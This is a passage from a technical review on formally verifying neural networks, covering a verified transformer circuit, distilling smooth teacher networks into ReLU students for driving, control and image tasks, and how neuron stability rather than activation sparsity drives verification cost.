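The fourth property does cover a continuous region, but one that begins after the last activation function. Without a final normalization, the difference between the two scores is an affine function of the final vector, with weights d. Changing each entry of the vector by at most ε changes this difference by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in d. Dividing the original difference by that sum directly gives the largest safe ε, which ranged from 0.015 to 0.036 across the prompts.

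If the region had covered changes to the embeddings, the LeakyReLU neurons in the first feed-forward block could have changed state, and the verifier would have had to split cases. The 66.61 seconds therefore do not show how long an exact verifier would need for an ordinary input region. As Somani concedes, running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to compare its choices with the correct ones.

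Somani states that the proof doesn't show that the original attention head followed the rule, or that the unmodified model contained a three-connection circuit. The proof also doesn't extend to other prompts, the rest of the vocabulary or the whole language model. The solver found a short artificial input outside the list on which the circuit fails.

The full model can answer most of the listed prompts without the mechanism that the proof covers. Before replacing anything, Somani disabled the two attention heads first selected for the task, including the one that ended up in the circuit, and the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly.

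A similar attempt with closing brackets failed because the only circuit that answered every new test prompt correctly used all 144 attention heads, so there was no small part to verify. For circuits whose attention is hard to encode, Somani suggests training a small ReLU network to imitate them and verifying that network instead.

The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the key figures come from single training runs. Somani has released the code and the verification record for each prompt, so others can check the arithmetic more easily than repeat the training.

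Rounding limits any proof about a deployed network, and it also affected this experiment. When Somani merged the former LayerNorms into the neighboring weights, the outputs at first differed noticeably from the unmerged model's, even though the two models are algebraically identical. The difference came from rounding in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in deployed models. In 32-bit arithmetic, every score differed by less than 0.0001.

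## Training a compact ReLU student from a smooth teacher

The designer of a student network chooses every layer, so the student can omit the attention, normalization and gates that keep a converted transformer from being piecewise linear. In experiments with driving networks, controllers and image classifiers, students were far easier to verify than their teachers, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of replacing a smooth activation function.

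### What the designer chooses

An activation swap keeps the teacher's layers, so a network with 80,000 smooth neurons becomes one with 80,000 ReLUs. Distillation requires only the teacher's outputs, so the student can have fewer layers, narrower layers or different types of layers, and the teacher need not be a single neural network. In *Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the teacher is a weighted mixture of two controllers, one of which is a polynomial in one of the test systems.

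The student's hidden layers have no counterparts in the teacher unless the designer gives them matching sizes, so the training loss often compares only the two networks' final outputs.

A wider student can match its teacher more closely but may take longer to verify. For example, a ReLU student can match tanh between 0 and 1 to within 0.024 using two straight pieces of equal length, and to within 0.001 using ten. The error falls with the square of the number of pieces, but each extra piece takes another ReLU neuron, which may need its own case split.

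Training inputs are easy to obtain because the teacher can label any input, so no human labels are needed. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) recommends using the teacher's own training data where it is available. For a controller, the designer can let the teacher run the system from random starting points and record its actions. Inputs from the region that the verifier will later examine are also useful, since the student's behavior matters most there.

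### Loss functions

For a classifier, distillation usually softens the probabilities by dividing every class score by a temperature T before the softmax. Scores of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 94.6, 4.7 and 0.6 percent at T = 1, but 56.9, 26.9 and 16.3 percent at T = 4. The softened probabilities give the student a much stronger training signal that the second class should score higher than the third.

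De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, gives the standard loss in this form:

```
loss = label loss + λ·T²·KL(softened student, softened teacher)
```

The label loss measures the student's errors against the correct labels, and λ sets the weight on matching the teacher's outputs. At high temperatures, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the scores shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T², so the factor T² compensates.

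A controller outputs a number, such as a steering angle, so the usual loss is the squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's, averaged over the training inputs.

### Agreement at the training points

All these losses compare the networks at individual inputs. For example, let the teacher be tanh and the training inputs 0, 0.5 and 1. The following student matches the teacher at all three:

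```
A(x) = 0.924·ReLU(x) − 0.325·ReLU(x − 0.5)
```

So does a second student, which adds a narrow spike:

```
B(x) = A(x) + 20·ReLU(x − 0.6) − 40·ReLU(x − 0.7) + 20·ReLU(x − 0.8)
```

The three extra terms add up to zero for every x below 0.6 or above 0.8, so the spike doesn't affect the training loss. At x = 0.7, the teacher outputs 0.604, student A outputs 0.582 and student B outputs 2.582. Suppose the property to prove is that the output stays below 1 for all x between 0 and 1. It holds for the teacher and A but fails for B. Conversely, a teacher with a spike between training points could violate a property that its smoother student satisfies.

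Limiting the slopes rules out such spikes. If the teacher's slope never exceeds K, the student's never exceeds L, and they agree at points a distance h apart, then between those points they can differ by at most (K + L)·h/2. For A and tanh, whose slopes are at most 1, the bound is 0.5. For B, whose slope reaches about 20.6, it is 5.4.

In principle, this bound would extend a proof from the student to a smooth teacher, but the number of points it requires grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a controller with two inputs, a grid with 100 values per input has 10,000 points. A color image of 100 × 100 pixels has 30,000 inputs, so even a grid with two values per input would have 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ points.

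### Smaller driving networks

Shriver and colleagues applied distillation to two networks for autonomous vehicles. DAVE-2 computes a car's steering angle from a 100 × 100 pixel color image. It has 82,669 neurons in 13 layers, including five convolutional and four fully connected layers. DroNet computes a drone's steering angle and probability of collision from a 200 × 200 pixel grayscale image. It has more than 475,000 neurons, arranged in a convolutional layer with max pooling, three residual blocks and a fully connected layer.

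Their tool builds the student's architecture by editing the teacher's. It can drop layers, shrink a layer or the input image by a chosen factor, and remove the shortcut from a residual block, which some verifiers do not support. (This last operation is named "linearize", but the block keeps its activation functions.) After each edit, the tool adjusts the neighboring layers so their sizes fit. It then trains the student on the teacher's outputs. Training took about 11 hours on average.

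Each property to prove required that if an image differs from a given test image by at most 2 in every pixel value, the steering angle must stay within 10 degrees of a target, or the collision prediction must stay the same. Shriver and colleagues tested 10 such properties for DAVE-2 and 20 for DroNet.

| Teacher and verifier | Student | Result for the teacher | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
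| DAVE-2, Reluplex | no convolutional layers | not supported | 10 of 10 proved, under a minute each |
| DroNet, ERAN | one block, without its shortcut | not supported | 8 of 20 proved, about 10 minutes each |
| DAVE-2, Neurify | five layers fewer | no answers after 20,318 seconds each | 10 of 10 proved, 2,449 seconds each |
| DroNet, Planet | one block, 10 × 10 input | no answers within 24 hours each | 1 of 20 proved, 2 refuted |

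Neither teacher provides evidence about replacing smooth activations. Shriver and colleagues do not state which activation functions the teachers used, but Neurify and Planet, which both require ReLU, accepted the original networks. The hidden layers were therefore almost certainly ReLU already, and the gains came from fewer neurons, fewer layers and simpler layer types.

ERAN failed to prove 12 properties, which Shriver and colleagues list as false. In the mode they used, ERAN is an incomplete verifier, so its failure to prove a property doesn't show that the property is false. For the steering angle, they checked whether ERAN's estimated range of outputs lay within the permitted limits, and that range can extend past the limits even when no real output does.

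Reluplex and Planet are the exact verifiers in this group. Planet settled only three of its 20 properties, even with the input reduced from 40,000 pixels to 100. The one proof took just under 20 minutes. The two refutations took an average of 12.6 hours according to the results table, but 16.5 hours according to the text. Shriver and colleagues don't report how accurate this student was.

Shrinking the input does not necessarily weaken the property. If each of the 100 pixels is the average of a block of camera pixels, changing every camera pixel by at most 2 changes every average by at most 2. A proof over the small images then covers all the full-size images in the original region, as long as the deployed system shrinks its images the same way.

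### Accuracy against verification time

Shriver and colleagues also built 16 students of DAVE-2 to find ones that were accurate and quick to verify. They required each student to have a mean squared error below 0.01 relative to the teacher, and Neurify to return an answer for every property within three hours. Three students met both conditions. The table shows the teacher and some of the students.

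| Network | Neurons | Error relative to the teacher | Neurify on the 10 properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82,669 | 0 | no answers, about 20,000 seconds each |
| Two fully connected layers dropped | 81,405 | 0.003 | all settled, under 3 hours each |
| Two convolutional layers dropped | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 settled |
| Three convolutional layers dropped | 74,045 | 0.008 | all settled, about 5,000 seconds each |
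| Four convolutional layers dropped | 56,621 | 0.008 | all settled, under 3 hours each |
| Six layers dropped | 161 | 0.062 | about 30 seconds each |
| One computing layer kept | 11 | 0.062 | all settled within seconds |

An error of 0.008 is as large as the teacher's own mean squared error against the recorded steering angles. If the angles are in radians, the student typically differs from the teacher by about 5 degrees at an error of 0.008 and by about 14 degrees at 0.062. A difference of 5 degrees could be acceptable for some purposes, but 14 degrees exceeds the 10 degrees that the properties allow.

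The smallest students may have learned nothing about the images. The networks with 11 and 161 neurons have the same error of 0.062, and so does the much wider student that Shriver and colleagues made for Reluplex. The simplest explanation is that all three output nearly the same angle for every image, since the best constant output has the same error whatever the size of the network. A constant output doesn't change with the pixels, and it would satisfy the steering properties for any image where the driver was going almost straight. We would then learn very little about driving from Reluplex's ten proofs. Shriver and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would be easy to check by comparing a student's error with that of a constant output.

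The number of neurons is a poor guide to verification time, because depth and layer type can matter more. Dropping two fully connected layers removed only 1,264 neurons, but Neurify could then prove every property. Dropping two convolutional layers removed 4,736 neurons, and four properties remained unsettled. One likely reason is that a fully connected layer mixes all its inputs, so errors in the verifier's bounds accumulate quickly from one such layer to the next.

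The study does not compare the students with networks of the same architectures trained directly on the recorded steering angles. Some of those networks might have done as well without a teacher, so the results support using smaller networks more clearly than they support distillation.

### Distilled controllers

Controllers are better candidates for distillation because they often have only a few inputs. However, the properties to verify are different, since the verifier has to follow the controller and the physical system together over many time steps and show that the system stays within safe limits or reaches its goal.

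Work on distilled controllers aims mainly for a small Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a difference between two inputs. In one dimension, this is the steepest slope. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) describes the verification-aware distillation that Fan, Huang and colleagues introduced in 2019. At each training step, the method calculates one gradient for the squared error and another for the Lipschitz constant. If the two point in broadly the same direction, the weights move in the direction halfway between them. If they conflict, the method removes the part of the error gradient that would raise the Lipschitz constant and follows what is left.

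For example, suppose the network has two weights, the error gradient is (1, 0) and the Lipschitz gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). The gradients conflict because their dot product, −0.6, is negative. Removing the error gradient's component along the Lipschitz gradient leaves (0.64, 0.48), which is perpendicular to the Lipschitz gradient. A small step against this direction lowers the error and leaves the Lipschitz constant almost unchanged.

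*Cocktail* reaches the same goal more indirectly. Wang and colleagues add a penalty on the squared weights and, at randomly chosen training steps, shift the input slightly in the direction that increases the student's error most. The student still has to reproduce the teacher's output for the unshifted input, which discourages steep slopes. They compared this with plain distillation on three simulated systems:

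| System | Lipschitz constant, plain | Lipschitz constant, Cocktail | Safe starts, plain | Safe starts, Cocktail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 20.5 | 7.6 | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Three-dimensional system | 12.1 | 7.1 | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| Cart with a balancing pole | 126.1 | 72.5 | 99.0% | 98.6% |

The smoother students were about as safe in simulation as the plain ones and much easier to verify. For the oscillator, the verifier took about 32 minutes to find a set of states that the system never leaves, compared with about 11 hours for the plain student. For the three-dimensional system, the verifier confirmed within minutes that the Cocktail student was safe over 15 time steps from a small set of starting states. With the plain student, the verifier crashed with a memory access error after 12 steps, even though the two students' Lipschitz constants differed by less than a factor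 of two.

These times do not carry over to exact verifiers. Wang and colleagues first enclose the student in a polynomial plus or minus an error bound, then verify the polynomial. A steeper network needs a higher-degree polynomial or more subdivisions of the input region, which is why the Lipschitz constant matters so much. The method works for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid, and they do not state which their student used. For an exact verifier, smaller slopes would instead help by narrowing the range of each pre-activation, so that fewer ReLU neurons could change state within the region. Neither *Cocktail* nor *Bridging Dimensions* measured this effect.

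### From images to physical states

Geng and colleagues used distillation to verify controllers that take images as input. Their teachers were convolutional networks that balanced a pendulum, drove a car up a hill, and balanced a pole on a moving cart, all in simulation. The students were small feed-forward networks that received the physical state, such as an angle and its rate of change, instead of the image. Training them required images paired with the true states, which a developer could collect in a test facility with extra sensors.

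The verifier, POLAR, encloses the network in polynomials, as in *Cocktail*, and does not require ReLU. If a student differed too much from the teacher, the procedure split the region of starting states and trained a separate student for each part. If POLAR's bounds were too loose, the procedure retrained the student with a tighter upper limit on its Lipschitz constant.

In this method, the teacher, an image controller, remains in use, so the proof about the students has to extend to it. Geng and colleagues estimate how far teacher and student can diverge by running both from the same 60 random starting states in each small region and recording the largest distance between their paths for each starting state. For a new random starting state, the distance stays below the 58th smallest of these 60 values with a probability of at least 95 percent. They then add that value as a margin around the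 set of states the student can reach and check whether the wider set still lies within the goal.

In the pendulum task, the method proved 79 percent of the truly safe starting regions safe with four students, compared with 47 percent with one student and 66 percent for a purely statistical method without a student. It proved 72 percent of such regions safe for the car and 75 percent for the cart. At least 97.9 percent of the regions it declared safe were safe in simulation.

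However, the theoretical guarantee seems weaker than Geng and colleagues claim. They state a theorem that, with a probability of at least 95 percent, the widened set contains every state the image controller can reach. But their sampling argument covers only one new random starting state. If the controller behaved very differently from the student in 3 percent of the starting region, a random start would still stay within the bound 97 percent of the time, but the set could miss the dangerous paths from that 3 percent every time. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification. A developer who needs a guarantee for every starting state would have to deploy the student and give it a reliable measurement of the physical state.

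### Robust teachers and certifiable students

In the experiments so far, the students differed from their teachers in size, layer type or inputs. De Palma kept all three the same. Teacher and student were both seven-layer convolutional ReLU networks, and only their training differed.

The teachers trained on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that an attack program chose to cause mistakes. This training makes a network hard to fool in practice, but verifiers usually can't prove its robustness in reasonable time. The students also trained on adversarial examples, but their loss included bounds from interval arithmetic, which calculates lower and upper limits for each neuron's value over the whole input region, one layer at a time.

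De Palma's distillation term uses the same bounds to compare the two networks' features, the outputs of the last hidden layer, over a region instead of at single points. Suppose one student feature lies between 0.2 and 0.9 over the region, and the teacher's value for the original image is 0.5. The largest possible squared difference is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. Adding these maximums for all features gives an upper limit on the squared distance to the teacher. Lowering this limit moves the student's features toward the teacher's and narrows their range.

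In practice, interval bounds are so wide that training on them alone damages accuracy. De Palma shrinks each interval toward the student's feature value for the adversarial example, keeping only a fraction α of its width. With α = 0.01 and an adversarial value of 0.6, the interval from 0.2 to 0.9 becomes 0.596 to 0.603. De Palma used this α for the small perturbations on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for the larger ones. With an α as small as 0.01, the loss no longer limits the distance over the whole region, so a verifier has to provide the proof after training.

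De Palma ran a verifier that splits the problem into cases and allowed it up to 600 seconds per image. An image counts as certified if the verifier proves that the network classifies it correctly throughout the region.

| Dataset and ε | Teacher accuracy | Teacher certified | Student accuracy | Student certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2% | 1.2% | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2% | 0.0% | 55.1% | 35.8% |
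| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2% | 17.4% | 43.8% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 40.3% | 0.0% | 28.2% | 5.6% |

The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images, and on the last dataset these were unusually hard. The student's average over the full test set was about 14 percent.

A ReLU network can still be hard to verify, as the first teacher in the table shows. A strong set of attacks failed to fool it on 73.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images, so it is probably robust on many of them, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 1.2 percent of the images it tried. The student had the same number of ReLUs in the same arrangement, and the verifier certified more than 50 times as many images.

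Most of this improvement came from the interval bounds. With the same bounds but no teacher, the average certified share for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 was 63.5 percent. The teacher raised it to 64.4 percent and raised ordinary accuracy from 79.8 to 81.6 percent. On TinyImageNet, the teacher added 1.2 points to the certified share and 2.6 to accuracy. At ε = 8/255, it improved accuracy by about one point and left the certified share almost unchanged. De Palma chose some training settings by their results on the test images, a common practice in this field, so the absolute figures may be slightly too high.

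Teachers trained only on ordinary images gave worse results. Using an 18-layer residual network, a more accurate teacher with a different architecture, brought no benefit on TinyImageNet, possibly because it had trained for only 30 epochs instead of 100. Matching features worked better than matching class scores softened at a temperature of 20.

The teacher in this method does not have to use ReLU, because the loss uses only its feature values. A GELU teacher's features could fall as low as −0.17, which a ReLU output can't match, but the error would be small. De Palma's main experiments do not test such a teacher. The larger obstacle is that most smooth networks in use were not trained on adversarial examples, so they would probably be weaker teachers for this purpose.

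### A student as a test of an explanation

Somani trained small ReLU students to check explanations of how parts of a transformer work. The teachers were two circuits from transformers whose weights were mostly zero. One circuit closed quotations with the right mark, and the other counted brackets. Somani represented the inputs in a simplified form of limited length and trained a ReLU network to reproduce the circuit's choice for each one. Somani then searched for a short program, built from parts such as counters and on-off switches, that explained the circuit's behavior.

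Both programs agreed with the circuit on every example used to select them. A solver then searched for any allowed input on which a program and its ReLU student disagreed. For brackets, it proved that none exists. For quotations, it found `! " !`, for which the program gave a double quotation mark while the circuit and its ReLU student both gave a single one.

The double mark appears to be correct, since the quotation opened with one. The program therefore did the task correctly but misdescribed the circuit, and the examples had not revealed the difference. The counterexample rules out the type of program Somani searched for, but another type could still describe the circuit.

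A proof about the student can extend to the teacher here because the inputs are finite in number and Somani could compare the two on every allowed one. But the same exhaustive comparison would work directly on the program and the circuit, without a ReLU network in between. The student is needed only when there are too many inputs to list, and then its agreement with the teacher is again uncertain.

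## Neurons that are usually zero and neurons that are fixed over a region

A network with many zeros can still leave many case splits, contrary to the last premise in the case for conversion, because a neuron that is usually off may change state somewhere in the input region. Whether it can depends on how far its pre-activation is from zero and how far that pre-activation can move within the region.

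### Two definitions

Let zⱼ(x) be the pre-activation of neuron j for input x, n the number of neurons, and R the input region.

```
activation sparsity = (1/n) · Σⱼ P(zⱼ(x) ≤ 0), for x drawn from typical inputs

neuron j is stable over R if  zⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every x in R
                         or   zⱼ(x) ≥ 0 for every x in R
```

Sparsity is an average, so rare exceptions hardly change it, but a single exception within the region R makes a neuron unstable. Stability also depends on the choice of R. If R is a single point, every neuron is stable, however many zeros the network has. As R grows, stable neurons can become unstable, but unstable neurons cannot become stable.

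Suppose a network's activations are 97 percent zeros on average over the points of R. It could be that 3 percent of the neurons are on throughout R and the rest are off throughout, so the verifier has no neurons to split. But the sparsity would be the same if each neuron were on in only its own 3 percent of R, and then every neuron would be unstable.

Verification difficulty depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. Xiao and colleagues expect a model with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

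| Over typical inputs | Over the region | Example range of z in the region | Adds to sparsity? | Needs a case split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually zero | Stable | −0.9 to −0.1 | Yes | No |
| Usually zero | Unstable | −0.7 to 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Usually active | Stable | 0.1 to 0.9 | Hardly | No |
| Usually active | Unstable | −0.1 to 0.7 | Hardly | Yes |

A neuron that is always active adds nothing to sparsity, but it needs no case split because the verifier can replace max(0, z) with z. A network could therefore have almost no zeros and still be easy to verify. A neuron that is usually zero can be active throughout the region around an unusual input.

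Some neurons in the OPT models show that a neuron can be usually zero without being fixed over a region, or the reverse. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) describes one in the 66-billion-parameter version that responds to almost nothing but the word "weather". It is zero for nearly every token, but it is probably unstable if the input region includes texts with one word changed to "weather". Other neurons are on only in certain ranges of token positions, whatever the text says. A neuron that is on at half of all positions adds relatively little sparsity, yet at a fixed position it seems to keep its state when the text changes.

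### How far a pre-activation can move

A neuron in the first layer might have a pre-activation of −0.3 at the original input. The absolute values of its weights add up to 40, and the region lets each input change by at most 0.01. If every input changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the pre-activation, the pre-activation rises by 40 × 0.01 = 0.4. It can fall by the same amount, so it ranges from −0.7 to 0.1 over the region. The neuron is therefore unstable, even though it outputs zero at the original input.

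In general, a first-layer neuron with pre-activation z and weights wᵢ is stable if

```
|z| ≥ ε · Σᵢ|wᵢ|
```

where ε is the largest change to each input. The table varies one quantity at a time, except in the last row.

| Change to the example | z | Sum of absolute weights | ε | Range | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | −0.7 to 0.1 | No |
| Larger margin | −0.5 | 40 | 0.01 | −0.9 to −0.1 | Yes |
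| Smaller weights | −0.3 | 25 | 0.01 | −0.55 to −0.05 | Yes |
| Smaller region | −0.3 | 40 | 0.005 | −0.5 to −0.1 | Yes |
| Weights and bias ten times as large | −3 | 400 | 0.01 | −7 to 1 | No |

The last row shows that a neuron may not stay fixed over the region even if its pre-activation is far below zero. Multiplying the neuron's weights and bias by ten moves its pre-activation ten times further from zero, but also makes its range over the region ten times wider. A histogram of pre-activations therefore isn't enough to predict stability without also knowing how far each one can move.

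Neurons with many small weights are especially sensitive to changes in every input at once, such as tiny changes to every pixel of an image. If each input changes by at most ε, a single weight of 1 moves the pre-activation by at most ε. With 1,600 weights of 0.025, which have the same sum of squares, the pre-activation can move by up to 40ε.

The *sparse local radius* is a similar margin for regions that limit the Euclidean length of the change to the input. If a neuron with weight vector w and pre-activation z is off, it stays off for any change shorter than |z|/‖w‖. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) uses this to calculate a radius within which a chosen number of neurons is certain to stay off. The radius generally shrinks as that number grows. If three neurons have margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the radius is 0.5 for keeping one of them off but only 0.1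 for keeping all three off.

In later layers, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of earlier neurons, which can't vary independently. An earlier neuron that is stably off always outputs zero, so it doesn't widen the ranges of later neurons. Zeros that persist over the region can therefore make later neurons easier to verify. *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks* (2023) uses a similar radius, covering changes to both inputs and weights, to show how stable zeros make the output less sensitive.

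### Zeros that persist through a text

Mirzadeh and colleagues measure something close to this persistence in language models. Their aggregated sparsity is the share of neurons that stay off for all the first t tokens of a text. For one token it equals ordinary sparsity, and it cannot rise as t grows. If it were computed over every point in an input region instead, it would equal the share of neurons that are stably off.

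In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model described earlier, 97 percent of neurons were zero for each token, and about half remained unused over 150 tokens. The unused share would have been 1 percent if neurons fired independently and 97 percent if the same neurons fired for every token.

The zeros thus persist much more than they would if neurons fired independently, which gives the premise some support. However, almost half of the neurons that were off for a typical token came on elsewhere in the 150 tokens, so the share that stayed off throughout was far below the average of 97 percent zeros per token.

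The overlap could come from neurons that never fire rather than from similarity between the tokens of a text. If half of the neurons never fired and the other half each fired independently for 6 percent of tokens, the model would also have 97 percent zeros, and half of its neurons would remain unused after 150 tokens. Some OPT models do contain many neurons that seem never to fire. Voita and colleagues ran more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics, legal texts and other material through models of several sizes. In some layers in the first half of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70 percent of the neurons never fired in the test. Every neuron in the second half fired at least once.

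Another experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues tested how much the changes of state matter. After reading 128 tokens, the model alternated between generating 16 tokens normally and generating 16 using only the weights already loaded for earlier tokens. Perplexity rose slightly, whereas keeping a random selection of weights raised it noticeably. The slight rise may be acceptable for efficiency, but it shows that some of the omitted neurons would have turned on, because omitting neurons that stay off cannot change the output. An exact proof therefore could not assume that they stay off.

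The token measurements don't directly give the number of case splits either. Successive tokens can be very different inputs, so a neuron that changes state between them may still be stable under a small change to one token, and a neuron that stays off for all 150 tokens may be close to switching on at one of them.

### Why sampling cannot prove stability

A neuron is unstable if one input turns it on and another turns it off, but seeing it in only one state does not prove that it is stable, no matter how many inputs one tries.

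If the 20 million tokens were independent random samples, we could be 95 percent confident that a neuron that never fired on them fires for fewer than about one in 7 million tokens from the same sources. This is strong evidence about typical text, but it does not rule out a rare token that turns the neuron on, as Voita and colleagues acknowledge. A continuous region around a token's vector also includes vectors that correspond to no token, and running the network on more text cannot test those.

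Random sampling inside the region cannot prove that a neuron stays at zero throughout it. Suppose the neuron in the worked example has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.4. Raising every input by 0.01 produces a pre-activation of 0.1, so the neuron can turn on within the region. To turn it on, the changes to the inputs must add up to more than 0.75, out of a possible 1. If each change is drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01, the changes mostly cancel, and the probability of reaching 0.75 is below 10⁻⁴⁶. No practical number of samples would find an input that turns the neuron on.

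For a first-layer neuron, the signs of the weights reveal this input immediately. Deeper neurons require a search. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, designed one to find neurons that they could remove without changing a network's output. It works in three steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and discard every neuron that appears in both states.
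2. Use a mixed-integer linear program to find a valid image that puts as many of the remaining neurons as possible into the state not yet seen, and discard those neurons too.
3. Repeat until the solver proves that no such image exists. The neurons that are left are stable.

The first step alone left an average of 32 percent of the neurons in classifiers of handwritten digits and 41 percent in classifiers for CIFAR-10. Only about 1 percent of these neurons changed state on the test images, so a neuron's state on the samples was a good guide to its state on other samples.

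They were a poor guide to the whole set of valid images. In digit classifiers with two layers of 100 neurons, trained without a penalty on weight size, the complete search found no removable neurons in any of five training runs. None were stably off, since the method can always remove those. Some may have been stably on, because the method removes those only if other neurons can reproduce their outputs. The 32 percent average probably includes networks trained with a weight penalty, so the two results may come from different networks. With a suitable penalty, Serra and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the neurons in sufficiently large digit classifiers without lowering accuracy.

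Their region was also extreme because it contained every possible 28 × 28 grayscale image, most of which look like noise. A region around one photograph is far smaller and leaves many more neurons stable. Tjeng and colleagues measured how much this helps in a digit classifier with perturbations of at most 0.1 per pixel. They compared two ways of calculating the pre-activation bounds, keeping the question and the network's zeros the same. When their program calculated the bounds over the perturbation region, the solver took an average of 0.08 seconds per image. When it calculated them over all valid images and applied the perturbation limit only afterwards, the solver took 56 seconds.

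### Stability that a verifier can prove

Verifiers usually work with an outer estimate of each pre-activation's range and treat a neuron as unstable if that estimate includes both positive and negative values. They can therefore misclassify a stable neuron, whose true range does not cross zero.

The cheapest estimates come from interval arithmetic. For a first-layer neuron, it gives the exact range when every input can vary independently within its own limits. In later layers it ignores the connections between neurons. The following example adapts one by Xiao and colleagues, for an input x between 0 and 1:

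```
h₁ = ReLU(x + 2)       range 2 to 3
h₂ = ReLU(2 − x)       range 1 to 2
z  = h₁ + h₂ − 3.5     interval estimate −0.5 to 1.5
```

Both first-layer neurons are always on, so the next neuron's pre-activation is z = (x + 2) + (2 − x) − 3.5 = 0.5 for every x, and that neuron is stable. Interval arithmetic would label it unstable because it gives a lower bound of −0.5 by combining the smallest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which don't occur at the same x.

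Such errors accumulate with depth. If the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 3, interval arithmetic can triple the width of the ranges at every layer. An initial width of 0.02 could become 4.86 after five layers, even if the true ranges stayed narrow.

Xiao and colleagues compared interval estimates with the slower bounds in the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. Their digit classifier had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons, and ε was 0.1. The table shows the average number of neurons that each method left unstable per image.

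| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 61.1 | 188.4 | 70.0 |
| Improved interval arithmetic | 61.1 | 186.0 | 43.4 |
| Verifier's bounds | 61.1 | 185.3 | 31.7 |

In the third layer, ordinary interval arithmetic more than doubled the count. The improved version removed most of the excess by substituting the formulas of stably active neurons, as in the example above. These neurons also tighten the bounds on later layers, because the verifier can cancel their common terms.

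The verifier's counts may still be too high, although Xiao and colleagues call them exact. They used the verifier's default bounds, which come from ordinary linear programs. These linear programs allow some combinations of values that the network can't produce, so a neuron the verifier leaves undecided may be stable. Only a complete search would settle every case, and for some neurons that could be as hard as the original verification problem.

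Verifiers can reduce computation time by doing extra work only where it could matter. The program by Tjeng and colleagues starts with interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undecided. In the digit classifier mentioned above, this cut the average time for calculating bounds from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds.

An engineer can find lower and upper limits on the number of unstable neurons in a converted network. The lower limit is the number of neurons that change state across sampled or adversarial inputs in the region, and the upper limit is the number that the verifier's bounds leave undecided. If the gap between these limits is wide, better bounds might remove many case splits. Interval arithmetic would probably leave a wider gap for a deep network, such as a converted ResNet-18, than for this three-layer classifier.

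### Zeros and stability in the same network

None of the conversion studies discussed so far counts unstable neurons. The closest evidence is an experiment by Xiao and colleagues on a digit classifier that used ReLU from the start and was trained on adversarial examples. They removed ReLUs that rarely changed state, replacing a ReLU with zero if fewer than 10 percent of the training images turned it on, and with the identity function (which returns its input unchanged) if fewer than 10 percent turned it off.

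| | Before replacement | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable neurons per image | 502.7 | 278.2 |
| Test accuracy | 98.99% | 98.94% |
| Images proved robust within 120 seconds | 89.1% | 91.6% |
| Average solving time | 11.7 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

The replacement removed 45 percent of the unstable neurons. This suggests that a large share of them had been in the same state for more than 90 percent of the training images but could change state within small regions around individual images. The 45 percent is an estimate of that share, because replacing one neuron also changes the ranges of later ones.

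The experiment doesn't measure the correlation between the two properties. Xiao and colleagues don't separate the neurons they replaced with zero from those they replaced with the identity, or report how many of the replaced neurons were already stable. A network with more zeros might still have fewer unstable neurons on average. To find out, one would have to measure, in the same converted network, each neuron's share of zeros over ordinary inputs and its stability around many of those inputs.

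Neurons that are usually zero can still help someone preparing a network for verification, because they are easy to find and are candidates for removal. But removing them changes the network, so any proof applies only to the edited version. In a language model, removing them could also delete neurons that respond to rare words, with little effect on average performance.

### Where conversion leaves the pre-activations

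A converted network would need many case splits if fine-tuning left many pre-activations close enough to zero to change sign within the region. The available measurements only partly show whether this happens.

Most pre-activations in the networks that Shvetsov and colleagues converted were already negative under GELU. But a GELU output close to zero doesn't show that a neuron is safely off, because pre-activations just below zero and far below it both produce such outputs. The output is −0.005 at a pre-activation of −0.01 and −0.004 at −3. The researchers' count of nearly vanishing outputs implies that at least 50 to 69 percent of all pre-activations in these networks lay between −5.5 and 0, a range too wide to show how many were close to zero.

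The Llama figures from Mirzadeh and colleagues give a better indication of how many pre-activations lie near zero. About 62 percent of the gate pre-activations were below 0 and 95 percent were below 1, so roughly a third were between 0 and 1. If these were evenly spread, and the density just below zero were the same, about 7 percent of all gate pre-activations would be within 0.1 of zero. The true figure depends on the shape of the distribution, and how far these pre-activations would move within an input region is unknown.

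Moving ReLU's threshold from 0 to b affects zeros and stability in different ways. Suppose, as a simplification, that the region can move every pre-activation by at most r. Then:

```
share of zeros     = P(z ≤ b)
share of unstable  = P(b − r < z < b + r)
```

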